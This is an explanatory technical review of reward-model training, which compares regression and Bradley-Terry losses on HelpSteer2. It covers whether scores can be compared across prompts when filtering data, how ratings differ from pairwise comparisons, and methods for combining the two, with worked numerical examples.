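Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a 4 for complexity means that an expert could have written the response and that people with only a basic education may not understand it. A 4 for verbosity means that the response is particularly long or wordy for what the user asked. Requesting the top score on every attribute therefore means asking for a long response in specialist language, even if the user wanted a short explanation.

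Such a request is also unusual. In HelpSteer2, a 4 is 3.3 standard deviations above the average for complexity and 2.6 above it for verbosity. A model trained on few examples of a combination of scores has to extrapolate from other examples to produce a matching response. Wang and colleagues warn that the dataset does not cover all combinations equally, so performance may vary between them.

The published averages and correlations suggest a more natural request. For a HelpSteer2 response with a helpfulness of 4, a straight-line estimate gives a complexity of about 1.8 and a verbosity of about 2.0. Both round to 2, the score Wang and colleagues chose for each.

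But the right verbosity varies from prompt to prompt. In the guidelines' example about the song, the more helpful answer was "No", which scored 0 for both complexity and verbosity. If a user requests the HelpSteer2 defaults, the squared differences from the request over all five attributes add up to 8 for "No" and 2 for the full sentence, so the less helpful answer adheres better to the request.

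## Whether scores can be compared across prompts

SteerLM's labels require scores that mean the same thing across prompts, and so does filtering responses with a single cutoff. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues argue that only regression reward models provide such scores. With a regression model, they argue, a response that scores 4 on one prompt is better than a response that scores 2 on another, but with a Bradley-Terry model it may not be. They infer this from the two loss functions and did not test it. Later experiments partly support the claim about regression, but they also show that Bradley-Terry scores are more comparable across prompts than the argument implies.

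### How each loss treats a prompt offset

Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the difference between any two of them, so it doesn't change any version of the Bradley-Terry loss.

Squared error behaves differently. Take all the rated responses to one prompt and call each score minus its rating the error. The average squared error then splits exactly into two parts:

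`squared error = within-prompt error + prompt-mean error`

`within-prompt error = average of (error - mean error)²`

`prompt-mean error = (mean score - mean rating)²`

The within-prompt error is small when the model spaces the responses as the raters did. The prompt-mean error is small when the scores are at the right level overall. Suppose raters gave two responses a 4 and a 2:

| Scores | Within-prompt error | Prompt-mean error | Squared error | Bradley-Terry loss |
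|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 3 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 3.5 and 2.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

If the correct scores for two responses to a prompt are 4 and 2, scores of 3 and 1 are both a point too low. The gap between them is right, so the within-prompt error is 0 and the whole loss comes from the error in the prompt mean. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same as for the correct scores, so training on it would never fix the mistake.

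The loss alone doesn't determine how a trained model scores responses. A regression model can still misjudge the average rating of responses to an unfamiliar prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't constrain the offsets between prompts, but they can still be right. The model computes every score with the same parameters, so a feature that lowers a response's score against its rival, such as a factual error, will probably lower it against responses to other prompts as well.

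Offsets don't affect best-of-n sampling or a comparison of two language models on the same prompts, but they do affect filtering a dataset that spans many prompts.

### Selecting responses from a mixed pool

The preprint *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) ran the most direct test of such filtering. It pooled responses to many prompts, kept the 30% with the highest scores, and averaged their human ratings. It also measured pair accuracy, which is how often a model ranks two responses to the same prompt in the same order as the human ratings.

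A small example shows how the two measures can come apart. Suppose a developer keeps two of these four responses:

| | Rating | Score | Score minus the prompt's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, response A | 4 | 3.8 | +0.4 |
| Prompt 1, response B | 3 | 3.0 | -0.4 |
| Prompt 2, response C | 2 | 2.2 | +0.6 |
| Prompt 2, response D | 1 | 1.0 | -0.6 |

Using the original scores, the developer selects A and B, which have an average rating of 3.5. After subtracting each prompt's mean, the developer selects A and C, which have an average rating of 3. Pair accuracy is 100% in both cases.

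### Correct, permuted and omitted means

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with three versions of the squared-error loss, all of which included the within-prompt error. The correct-mean version added the prompt-mean error, which makes it ordinary regression. The permuted-mean version shuffled the mean ratings among the prompts to test whether any target for the mean would help, for instance by keeping scores in a steady range. The omitted-mean version had no prompt-mean error.

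They started from two sizes of Qwen3, an open language model, and trained each version five times with different random seeds. The training data covered 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each, and the test covered another 1,123:

| Model size and training | Average rating of selected responses | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, correct means | 3.345 | 0.753 |
| 1.7 billion, permuted means | 3.234 | 0.747 |
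| 1.7 billion, omitted means | 3.226 | 0.761 |
| 0.6 billion, correct means | 3.297 | 0.734 |
| 0.6 billion, permuted means | 3.175 | 0.737 |
| 0.6 billion, omitted means | 3.202 | 0.742 |

At 1.7 billion parameters, using the correct means raised the average rating by 0.118 points compared with omitting them (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160). The correct means gave higher average ratings than both alternatives for every seed at both model sizes. But the models with omitted means had the highest pair accuracy, so choosing a model with a benchmark like RewardBench would have favored one that was worse for filtering.

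The 0.118-point difference compares with a possible gain of 0.958 points, from an average of 2.850 under random selection to 3.808 when selecting by the ratings themselves. The larger correct-mean model achieved about 52% of that gain, compared with 39% for the omitted-mean model. The ratings' means therefore help, but a model without them still selects far better than chance.

The comparison slightly favours the version with correct means, because Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose the training settings for ordinary regression and reused them for the other two versions. The omitted-mean models still had high pair accuracy, which suggests that the settings suited them well enough. Both model sizes are also tiny compared with NVIDIA's reward models.

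### Regression against Bradley-Terry on the same pairs

A second set of models comes closer to what Wang and colleagues claimed. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained them on 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs, this time including Bradley-Terry models, and gave ordinary regression and Bradley-Terry the same number of trials to find good settings. They tested the models on 378 HelpSteer prompts. With 1.7 billion parameters, the averages over five seeds were:

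| Training | Average rating of selected responses | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, correct means | 3.222 | 0.681 |
| Regression, omitted means | 3.162 | 0.650 |
| Regression, permuted means | 3.144 | 0.664 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 3.072 | 0.668 |
| Bradley-Terry | 3.042 | 0.668 |

Ordinary regression beat Bradley-Terry by 0.180 points at selecting responses across prompts. Its lead at picking the best of four responses to each prompt was only 0.016 points, which could easily be chance. The advantage therefore comes almost entirely from comparing responses to different prompts, as Wang and colleagues would expect.

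But mean ratings explain only part of the difference. The omitted-mean model had no more information about the prompt means than the Bradley-Terry model did, yet it scored 0.12 points higher, which is two-thirds of the full difference. One possible reason is that squared error trains the model to match the size of each rating gap, while the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the score gap widens. If the score gap for a prompt grows too wide, the better response will rank at the top of the pool even if it is ordinary. The margin version accounts for the size of the rating gap but still sets no upper limit on the score gap, and it did little better.

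### Removing the offsets of released models

If the offsets of a Bradley-Terry model were arbitrary, removing them should do no harm and might help. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this on six released reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three were trained on pair comparisons, and the other three predict attribute ratings. For each HelpSteer prompt, two small language models wrote twelve reference responses. The researchers then subtracted the average score of these references from the score of every rated response to that prompt, which leaves the order of responses within each prompt unchanged.

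| Reward model | Trained on | Average rating with original scores | Change after subtraction | Share of selection replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | Pairs | 3.27 | -0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | Pairs | 3.24 | -0.26 | 50% |
| Tulu 3 | Pairs | 3.20 | -0.15 | 38% |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | -0.13 | 28% |
| URM | Ratings | 3.28 | -0.15 | 31% |
| DPA | Ratings | 3.31 | -0.07 | 23% |

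Subtraction made selection worse for all six models. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3, it replaced half of the selected responses. The replacements had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the responses they replaced. Because only half of the selection changed, this difference of 0.66 lowered the overall average by 0.33. The losses appeared at every cutoff from the top 10% to the top 70%.

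The models trained on pairs lost about twice as much on average as the models trained on ratings. Their offsets, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not control, had been helping them pick good responses. With their original scores, they selected responses only about 0.07 points worse on average than the models trained on ratings did. Even that difference may partly reflect an unfair advantage, since ArmoRM and DPA were trained on HelpSteer ratings. *HelpSteer2* is right that Bradley-Terry training does not guarantee comparable scores, but in practice these models' scores were fairly comparable.

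Subtracting the references' average score hurts because some prompts do get better responses than others. An easy question raises the scores of both the references and the rated responses, so subtraction penalises every answer to it. After subtraction, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 selected responses came from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses.

The loss depends on which model writes the references. Six references from Phi-3.5-mini, another small model, caused a smaller loss than six from either of the original two models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried subtracting only a fraction of the average, choosing the fraction on half of the prompts and testing it on the other half. The best fraction was zero in all but one case. Formulas that gave the reference average its own weight changed the result by no more than 0.02 points, which is too little to count as a gain.

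The pattern mostly held in other tests. The researchers judged summaries of news articles by how many of the key facts they contained, and subtraction lowered the result for five of the six models, though the drop was clear for only four. On IFEval, where a program checks whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit, the share of selected responses that passed fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six. Two of Anthropic's language models, used as judges of the HelpSteer responses, also selected worse ones after subtraction, by 0.10 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

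### Errors in the offsets

Useful offsets can still contain errors. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts by length. All 17 released models they tested gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings differed by only 0.05, which could be chance. A developer filtering with one cutoff would therefore discard somewhat more responses to long prompts than the human ratings justify.

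Another test replaced every HelpSteer prompt with the same generic instruction. Across the six models, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating had been 0.40 to 0.58. It fell to between -0.03 and 0.15. Responses that shared an original prompt still got similar scores, presumably because they shared a subject and a style, but this similarity no longer had much to do with quality. The useful part of an offset seems to depend on the model reading the response together with its prompt.

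Better offsets could also improve the selection considerably. The researchers calculated that the six models would gain 0.36 to 0.48 points if they kept their order within each prompt but took the ideal number of responses from each. Correcting the order within prompts as well would add only another 0.04 to 0.06. No model could achieve all of the first gain, because a single annotator rated each HelpSteer response and the ideal selection benefits from ratings that are high by chance.

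### Did better selection improve a language model?

Selecting better-rated data is only worthwhile if it leads to better models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a pool of training data twice, once with the original scores and once with the scores after subtraction. Of the responses kept by either filter, only 30% were kept by both. They then used DPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on each selection.

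They detected no difference. But each trained model won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the untrained one, so the training had little effect whichever filter supplied the data. The judges were also unreliable. In one version of the test, one judge gave the same verdict in both presentation orders for only 22% to 27% of prompts, and the other for 8% to 12%. The test could easily have missed a real difference, and it remains unproven that better selection improves a finished language model.

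### Why HelpSteer2 ratings hardly differ between prompts

A regression model can learn comparable scores only if the ratings themselves are comparable. One way to examine this is the between-prompt share:

`between-prompt share = variance between prompts / (variance between prompts + variance within prompts)`

The share is 1 when all responses to a prompt have the same rating, and 0 when the ratings of two responses to one prompt are no more alike than those of two responses to different prompts. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance.

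For helpfulness, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate a share of 0.26 in HelpSteer's validation set and -0.01 in HelpSteer2's. The much larger training sets give a similar picture:

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Correctness | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Coherence | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Complexity | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Verbosity | 0.46 | 0.00 |

Some questions in HelpSteer2 are probably harder to answer well than others, but relative judgement may hide this in the scores. Raters saw both responses to a prompt, so they may have judged each partly against the other, as range-frequency theory predicts. If they give two mediocre answers to a hard question a 3 and a 1, and two good answers to an easy question a 4 and a 2, the contrast within each pair masks most of the difference between the questions. The verbosity ratings fit this explanation, since the longer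 of two responses looks wordy next to the shorter one.

The complexity ratings fit this explanation less well. Raters scored complexity in the same sitting, yet its share barely changed. Perhaps both answers to a question about physics need the same technical language, so they differ little in complexity. Whatever the reason, rating two responses together does not automatically remove the differences between prompts.

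The way the responses were produced may also explain the change. One model wrote all four responses to each HelpSteer prompt, so they tended to succeed or fail together. The two responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt always came from different sources, which made them less alike. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because more variety within pairs would reduce the share of variance that lies between prompts without removing the between-prompt variance itself, which fell from 0.22 squared points in the HelpSteer validation set to about zero in HelpSteer2. But pairing different sources can also place strong responses beside weak ones more often, which would hide some of the differences between prompts.

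Modrzejewski and Radzikowski do not propose relative judgement themselves. They say they cannot separate the effects of the response source, the raters and the rating procedure, all of which differ between the datasets. The prompts also differ. A study could isolate the effect of the procedure by having one group of raters score HelpSteer2 responses one at a time and another group score them in pairs.

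Relative judgement may have influenced the ratings, but they were not purely relative. If raters had scored each response only against its rival, every pair would have about the same average, and shuffling the averages during training would have done no harm. But for models trained on HelpSteer2 pairs, shuffling them lowered the average rating of selected HelpSteer responses by 0.078 points. This result is compatible with a share near 0, because even if quality were assigned at random, some pairs would contain two good responses and others two bad ones, and only the pair's average distinguishes these cases.

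Reward models' scores vary more between prompts than human ratings do. On HelpSteer2, the six released models had between-prompt shares of 0.34 to 0.64, compared with about 0 for human ratings. This could mean that the models exaggerate differences between prompts, or that the raters' procedure concealed real ones. The share alone doesn't show which explanation is right. A low share also doesn't make a reward model better for filtering, because stretching the top of the scale, for example, changes the share without changing which responses a developer would select.

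### Moving a cutoff to another dataset

An absolute score should let a developer choose a cutoff once and reuse it. To test this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cutoff that kept the top 30% of responses in one half of the HelpSteer validation set. In the other half, the same cutoff kept 26% to 35%, depending on the reward model. On HelpSteer2, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models and 32% to 33% for the sixth, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1.

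Some of this increase may be correct. HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings are slightly higher and more spread out than HelpSteer's, so more responses probably deserve a high score. The responses above the cutoff had similar average ratings in both datasets, from 3.19 to 3.39 in HelpSteer2 and from 3.17 to 3.34 in the other half of HelpSteer. The cutoff therefore kept average quality much more consistent than the amount of data.

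However, the cutoff let through more failures in HelpSteer2, where 3.4% to 8.5% of the selected responses had a helpfulness rating below 2, compared with 0.4% to 3.1% in the half of HelpSteer used to set the cutoff. This comparison assumes that a rating means the same thing in both datasets, which is doubtful if HelpSteer2's raters were judging responses partly against each other. A developer who reuses a cutoff on new data would be wise to have people rate a sample of the responses it selects.

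### WildReward on unrelated conversations

Peng and colleagues tested comparability with users' reactions instead of annotators' ratings. They took 948 WildChat conversations held out from training and labelled each response as accepted or rejected based on the user's next message. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen accepted response scores above a randomly chosen rejected one, usually from an unrelated conversation, which would be 0.5 if scores were random.

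WildReward did better on this test than the Bradley-Terry models that Peng and colleagues compared it with. They credit its training by ordinal regression. But WildReward was also trained on user reactions from WildChat, the same collection of chats used in the test, and those reactions were labelled by the same procedure. The other models were trained on other people's preferences between responses. WildReward may have done better because its training data made it better at predicting what annoys WildChat users.

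The HelpSteer tests are a neutral check on WildReward's advantage on WildChat, which did not carry over to annotators' ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that WildReward selected responses with an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six other released models but below all three that predict ratings. Subtracting the reference averages lowered that average by 0.165 points, also a typical loss.

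### Good across prompts, poor within them

A scorer can also have the opposite weakness. A judge that gave every answer to an easy question a 4 and every answer to a hard question a 2 would agree fairly well with human ratings over a whole dataset, but its scores would be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder case. A language-model judge scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels over all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response the judge scored highest for each prompt achieved 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones.

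The judge's coarse scale was part of the problem, since 67% of pairs tied. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, Landesberg asked the judge to compare them directly, and the share of the possible improvement rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some of that gain probably came from breaking ties. A finer score can also break some ties. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten sampled ratings per response from each Claude judge, but Haiku's scores still tied on 27% of pairs within prompts and Sonnet's on 36%. When the scores differed, both judges matched the human order about three-quarters of the time.

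## Ratings and pair comparisons of the same responses

Landesberg's language-model judge chose better responses when it compared two directly than when it scored each one. *HelpSteer2-Preference* let NVIDIA's researchers check whether people's comparisons also contain information that their ratings miss. For each HelpSteer2 prompt, annotators first rated both responses on the five attributes. They then picked the better response, indicated how strongly they preferred it, and wrote a short justification. The ratings and comparisons therefore come from the same people judging the same responses.

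An annotator who has just rated one response 4 and another 2 is unlikely to then prefer the one rated 2, so the ratings and preferences probably agree more than they would if the annotators had made the comparisons a week later.

### Agreement between annotators

Before any filtering, quadratic weighted kappa was 0.489 for the comparisons, close to the 0.465 for helpfulness ratings at the start of the HelpSteer2 project. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a comparison involves two responses rather than one. The comparison scale also has no 0, so two annotators who see almost no difference can be two points apart, at -1 and 1. The 0.465 dates from before the guidelines improved, and Wang and colleagues do not specify which stage of the project the 0.489 covers.

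*Diverging Preferences* reports a kappa of 0.389 for the difference between each annotator's two helpfulness ratings. This figure is more comparable to the 0.489 for direct comparisons, because both measure agreement about pairs. Annotators therefore seem to have agreed more when they compared the responses directly, though the two calculations may not cover exactly the same pairs.

Selecting the ratings that agreed most had raised kappa for helpfulness, and similar filtering raised it to 0.843 for comparisons. Wang and colleagues then dropped the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to 0, which left 7,118 pairs and a kappa of 0.878. Removing the middle of the scale spreads out the remaining preferences, which raises kappa. They compare the 0.878 with 0.791 for helpfulness ratings, but they did not remove the middle of the scale from those ratings, so 0.843 is the fairer figure to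 compare.

### Where the two labels differ

The overall preference and the difference between the two helpfulness ratings have a correlation of 0.90. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, however, 45.5% still show a consistent preference for one response. The published percentages imply this breakdown of all the pairs:

| | Comparison has a winner | Comparison is a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Different helpfulness ratings | 66% | 7% |
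| Equal helpfulness ratings | 12% | 15% |

Comparisons separate 12% of pairs that the ratings leave tied, while ratings separate 7% that the comparisons leave tied. A comparison can end in a tie even though each annotator had to choose. For example, preferences of -1, -1 and 1 average to about -0.3, which rounds to 0.

Rounding also creates some of the ties in the ratings. If three annotators give one response a 3, 3 and 4 and the other a 3, 3 and 2, the averages are 3.33 and 2.67, and both round to 3. Keeping the decimals would recover some of the information that the comparisons seem to add.

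Annotators slightly favoured the second response in both the comparisons and the ratings. They preferred the second in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and they rated the second more helpful in 39.3% and the first in 33.9%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may favour what they read last. Either way, asking for a comparison did not noticeably increase the gap.

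The justifications suggest that annotators used much the same standards to compare responses as to rate them. A language model labelled 77.5% of the justifications as discussing helpfulness, 61.4% correctness, 23.6% verbosity and 8.0% complexity.

### The 2024 RewardBench results

Wang and colleagues trained each type of reward model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct:

| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
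|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Scaled, started from helpfulness regression | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
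| The same, after extrapolation | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch differ by only 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as training uses all the information in it, including the strength of each preference.

The gain from combining ratings and comparisons is better evidence that the two differ. Training the helpfulness regression model further on the comparisons raised its score from 93.0 to 93.7. When Wang and colleagues used the same loss on pairs derived from the helpfulness ratings, the score was 92.9, so the gain seems to depend on having real comparisons.

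The reverse order did not work, as a regression model that started from the scaled Bradley-Terry model reached only 92.2. Wang and colleagues point out that a Bradley-Terry model's scores run from about -35 to 5, so the regression model's first predictions are far from the ratings of 0 to 4 and cause very large losses.

Extrapolation takes the change in each parameter from the regression model to the final model and extends it in the same direction. Wang and colleagues chose a factor of 1.52. If a factor of 1 means no extrapolation, a parameter that moved from 0.10 to 0.20 would end at 0.252. They tried 28 factors between 1.1 and 2.0, so part of the 0.4-point gain may be luck.

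Small differences in the table deserve little weight. For each type of model, Wang and colleagues tested up to four saved versions on RewardBench and reported the best. They also used RewardBench to choose the five attribute weights. When they retrained without the 42 prompts that shared a phrase of at least seven words with a RewardBench prompt, the score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. That drop is as large as the gain from extrapolation, although the prompts made up only 0.42% of the data.

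Filtering had a larger effect. Keeping the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed lowered the score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using every annotation instead of the three closest lowered it further, to 92.3. Removing disagreement therefore helped on this benchmark, where each task has a single right answer.

### How the scaled loss uses strength

The margin and scaled losses both use m, the strength of a preference from 1 to 3, but to different effect. The slope of each loss shows how strongly one training pair pushes the model to widen the gap:

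`plain push = sigmoid(-gap)`

`margin push = sigmoid(m - gap)`

`scaled push = m × sigmoid(-gap)`

| Gap | Annotators' preference | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -3 (wrong order) | Slightly better | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| -3 (wrong order) | Much better | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 3 (right order) | Slightly better | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 3 (right order) | Much better | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

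The gradient of the margin loss never exceeds 1 in size, so serious and minor mistakes get almost the same correction. The margin mostly increases the gradient on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The scaled loss has a gradient three times as large when the model gets a "much better" pair wrong, and this gradient shrinks quickly once the order is right.

Wang and colleagues add that annotators probably make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones, so the scaled loss gives less weight to the labels most likely to be wrong. But the loss assumes that "much better" should count three times as much as "slightly better", and an annotator who uses strong labels freely will have more influence on the model.

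### Which model for which job

Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering and Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning. They chose Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning because these were the most accurate, though regression models were a close second.

A Bradley-Terry score is hard to interpret on its own. With their best model, a RewardBench response that scored -15 was equally likely to be chosen or rejected. That model started from a regression model that predicted scores between 0 and 4, so training on comparisons did not preserve the original scale. Bradley-Terry scores can still work fairly well for selecting responses across prompts, even though their offset for each prompt is uncontrolled. However, a developer has to find the cutoff by experiment.

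Wang and colleagues suggest a third type of model for cases where a person makes the final decision. It reads both responses and writes a justification before choosing one. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, and 90.0 when trained to output only the choice.

The advice on reinforcement learning rests mainly on the best Bradley-Terry model's lead of 1.1 points over the best regression model, which scored 93.0 on RewardBench. The only regression model that Wang and colleagues tried as the reward was the older HelpSteer2 model, which scored 88.8. With PPO, it lowered the language model's Arena Hard score from 55.7 to 49.3, while their best Bradley-Terry model raised it to 58.6. The two reward models differed in starting model as well as in training method, so a fairer test would use the best regression model.

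The choice of algorithm mattered more. REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 85.0 on Arena Hard with the same Bradley-Terry model as the reward.

A higher RewardBench score may not lead to a better language model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, RewardBench scores correlate negatively with the results of reinforcement learning.

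### Experts who rated and compared the same paintings

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected both ratings and pair comparisons of 150 Chinese paintings. The paintings were divided into three categories of 50, one of which was landscapes, and five experts judged each category. The experts first rated each painting in their category from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared 612 of the category's 1,225 possible pairs on each quality, with ties allowed.

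The experts had unusually good help with the rating scale, since they studied reference paintings for each level beforehand and could look at them again at any time. Even so, their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Different panels saw different paintings, which may explain some of the range, but the reference paintings clearly did not produce a common scale.

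The experts agreed more when they compared responses than when they rated them. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's judgements into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match and 0 when they show no agreement. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

That test favours comparisons, because each ranking based on comparisons used 612 of them, while each ranking based on ratings used only 50. Zhao and colleagues therefore worked out which painting each expert had rated higher in each of the same 612 pairs. On this more equal basis, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs in their direct comparisons and on 28.7% in their ratings.

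The experts always made the comparisons after the ratings, when they already knew the paintings, and this familiarity may have helped them agree. The comparisons took about 108 hours in total, while the ratings took about 7.

For a fixed amount of expert time, ratings may be the better choice. One expert's comparisons took about 7 hours and gave a ranking that correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' ratings took less than an hour and a half in total and gave a ranking that correlated at 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. The second correlation is helped by greater overlap, because the three experts are among the five in the full ranking, but the difference in time is large.

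### Comparisons for order, ratings for scale

Zhao and colleagues then combined the ratings and pair comparisons into one score per painting for each quality. For each category and quality, they chose as anchors up to six paintings with average ratings near 2, 3 or 4 and close agreement among the experts. They gave each anchor a target Elo score, with 400 points between neighbouring rating levels.

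Next, they ran through all the comparisons 150 times, updating the Elo scores as they went. After each pass, they moved every anchor 15% of the way back to its target, so an anchor that had drifted 60 points too high came down by 9. A final formula converts an Elo score q to the original scale:

`score = 1 + 4 × sigmoid(a × q + b)`

The constants a and b come from fitting the formula to the anchors. If the anchors matched their targets exactly, a painting halfway between the level-3 and level-4 anchors would score 3.54, and one 400 points above the level-4 anchors would score 4.6.

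As a check, Zhao and colleagues replaced Elo with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.157 points with anchors and 0.282 without them, so the result depends little on the formula for processing comparisons. The agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are right, since both methods used the same comparisons and anchors.

No expert compared paintings from different categories, so the comparisons cannot show whether a good landscape is as good as a good flower painting. That depends on the anchors, but a separate panel rated each category. If the landscape panel was stricter, its level-3 anchors are better paintings than the level-3 anchors in other categories, and all landscapes will score too low.

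The same problem would be worse for HelpSteer2, because each prompt has only two responses and nobody compared responses to different prompts. Each prompt would need its own anchor, which in practice would have to come from the ratings.

### Editing scores to fit comparisons

*TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which is not by the NVIDIA team, uses comparisons to correct scores within small groups. Its reward models judge videos of robots attempting tasks, such as a robot arm putting an onion into a pot. The language model GPT-5-mini provided the training labels by scoring videos from 1 to 5 and comparing them. The scores and comparisons contradicted each other in 20.15% of pairs.

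Their method, isotonic regression, keeps the comparisons fixed and adjusts the scores so that none contradicts a comparison, while minimizing the sum of squared changes. It lists the items from worst to best according to the comparisons. Whenever a score is lower than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until no such pairs remain.

Suppose three videos have these scores:

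| Video | Place in the comparisons | Original score | Edited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Worst | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | Middle | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| C | Best | 3 | 4 | 5 |

B scored 5 and C scored 3, although C won their comparison, so both get the average, 4. The squared changes add up to 2. Swapping the two scores would also remove the contradiction, but the squared changes would then add up to 8.

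The edited scores are closer to the true ones, with a total squared error of 1 instead of 5. Wang, Zhan and colleagues prove that editing always brings the scores closer to the true ones when the original scores contradict at least one comparison and the comparisons match the order of the true scores. If the comparisons are wrong, editing can make the scores less accurate. For example, if the original scores of 2, 5 and 3 had been correct, the same edit would have raised the squared error from 0 to 2.

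Averaging leaves the group's mean unchanged, so the ratings still set the overall level and the comparisons affect only the order. But averaging can also erase the differences between videos. If the comparisons ranked three videos from worst to best and their scores were 4, 3 and 1, all three would get 2.67, which rounds to 3. The comparisons had a clear winner, but the tie counts as consistent because no score reverses a comparison. This is how the method reduces contradictions in the training data from 20.15% to zero.

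Groups in this dataset have at most three items, and fewer than 1% contained a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Experts corrected these cycles by hand. Larger groups would contain more cycles, and someone would have to resolve them before running isotonic regression.

On test videos labelled by people, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with this method scored 77.96 out of 100 overall, compared with 77.09 for one trained on the original labels. Its scores and comparisons agreed on 71.90% of pairs, up from 64.81%.

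It is unclear how much of this improvement came from editing the scores. Wang, Zhan and colleagues used the edited scores only in a second stage of reinforcement learning, which the model trained on the original labels did not go through. Before that stage, the new model's overall score was 76.59, below that of the model trained on the original labels. A fair control would repeat the second stage with unedited scores. Wang, Zhan and colleagues also did not test the method on human ratings, where contradictions may come more from haste or a change of mind than from the habits of one language model.

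### Training on both at once

Joint training leaves both sets of labels as they are. Zhang and colleagues, who presented their method at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, put two linear layers on top of one language model. One returns a single score for comparisons and the other returns the attribute ratings. The loss is the sum of the two usual losses:

`loss = average of [-log sigmoid(s_chosen - s_rejected)] + average of [Σ (predicted rating - rating)²]`

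The first average is over the compared pairs and the second is over the rated responses. These two sets can contain different texts. Both parts of the loss adjust the shared language model, so the ratings can affect the comparison score and vice versa.

A theorem by Zhang and colleagues relates the two outputs of a fully trained model:

`average predicted rating ≥ c × comparison score - e`

Here c and e are constants, and c is not negative. If c were 0.2 and e were 0.5, a response with a comparison score of 10 would have an average predicted rating of at least 1.5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a high comparison score guarantees reasonable attribute ratings, which would explain why the comparison score works well without the attribute ratings.

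The theorem proves less than this. It assumes that the hidden states are limited in size and that the two kinds of label are positively related overall. Both outputs are weighted sums of the same hidden state, so the size limit makes the inequality hold for any c once e is large enough, even without joint training. The guarantee is useful only when e is small, and the theorem does not show that e is small.

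A response with a higher guaranteed minimum can still have a lower predicted rating. With the same constants, a response with a comparison score of 10 has a guaranteed minimum of 1.5, and one with a score of 8 has a guaranteed minimum of 1.1. But the first response's predicted rating could be 2 and the second's could be 3.

The experiments are more convincing. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on one collection of comparisons and used prompts from another for reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. This out-of-distribution test is harder than the usual one because the prompts differ from those in the reward model's training data. The researchers used only the HelpSteer2 examples that also appeared among the comparisons, so the ratings added labels but no text.

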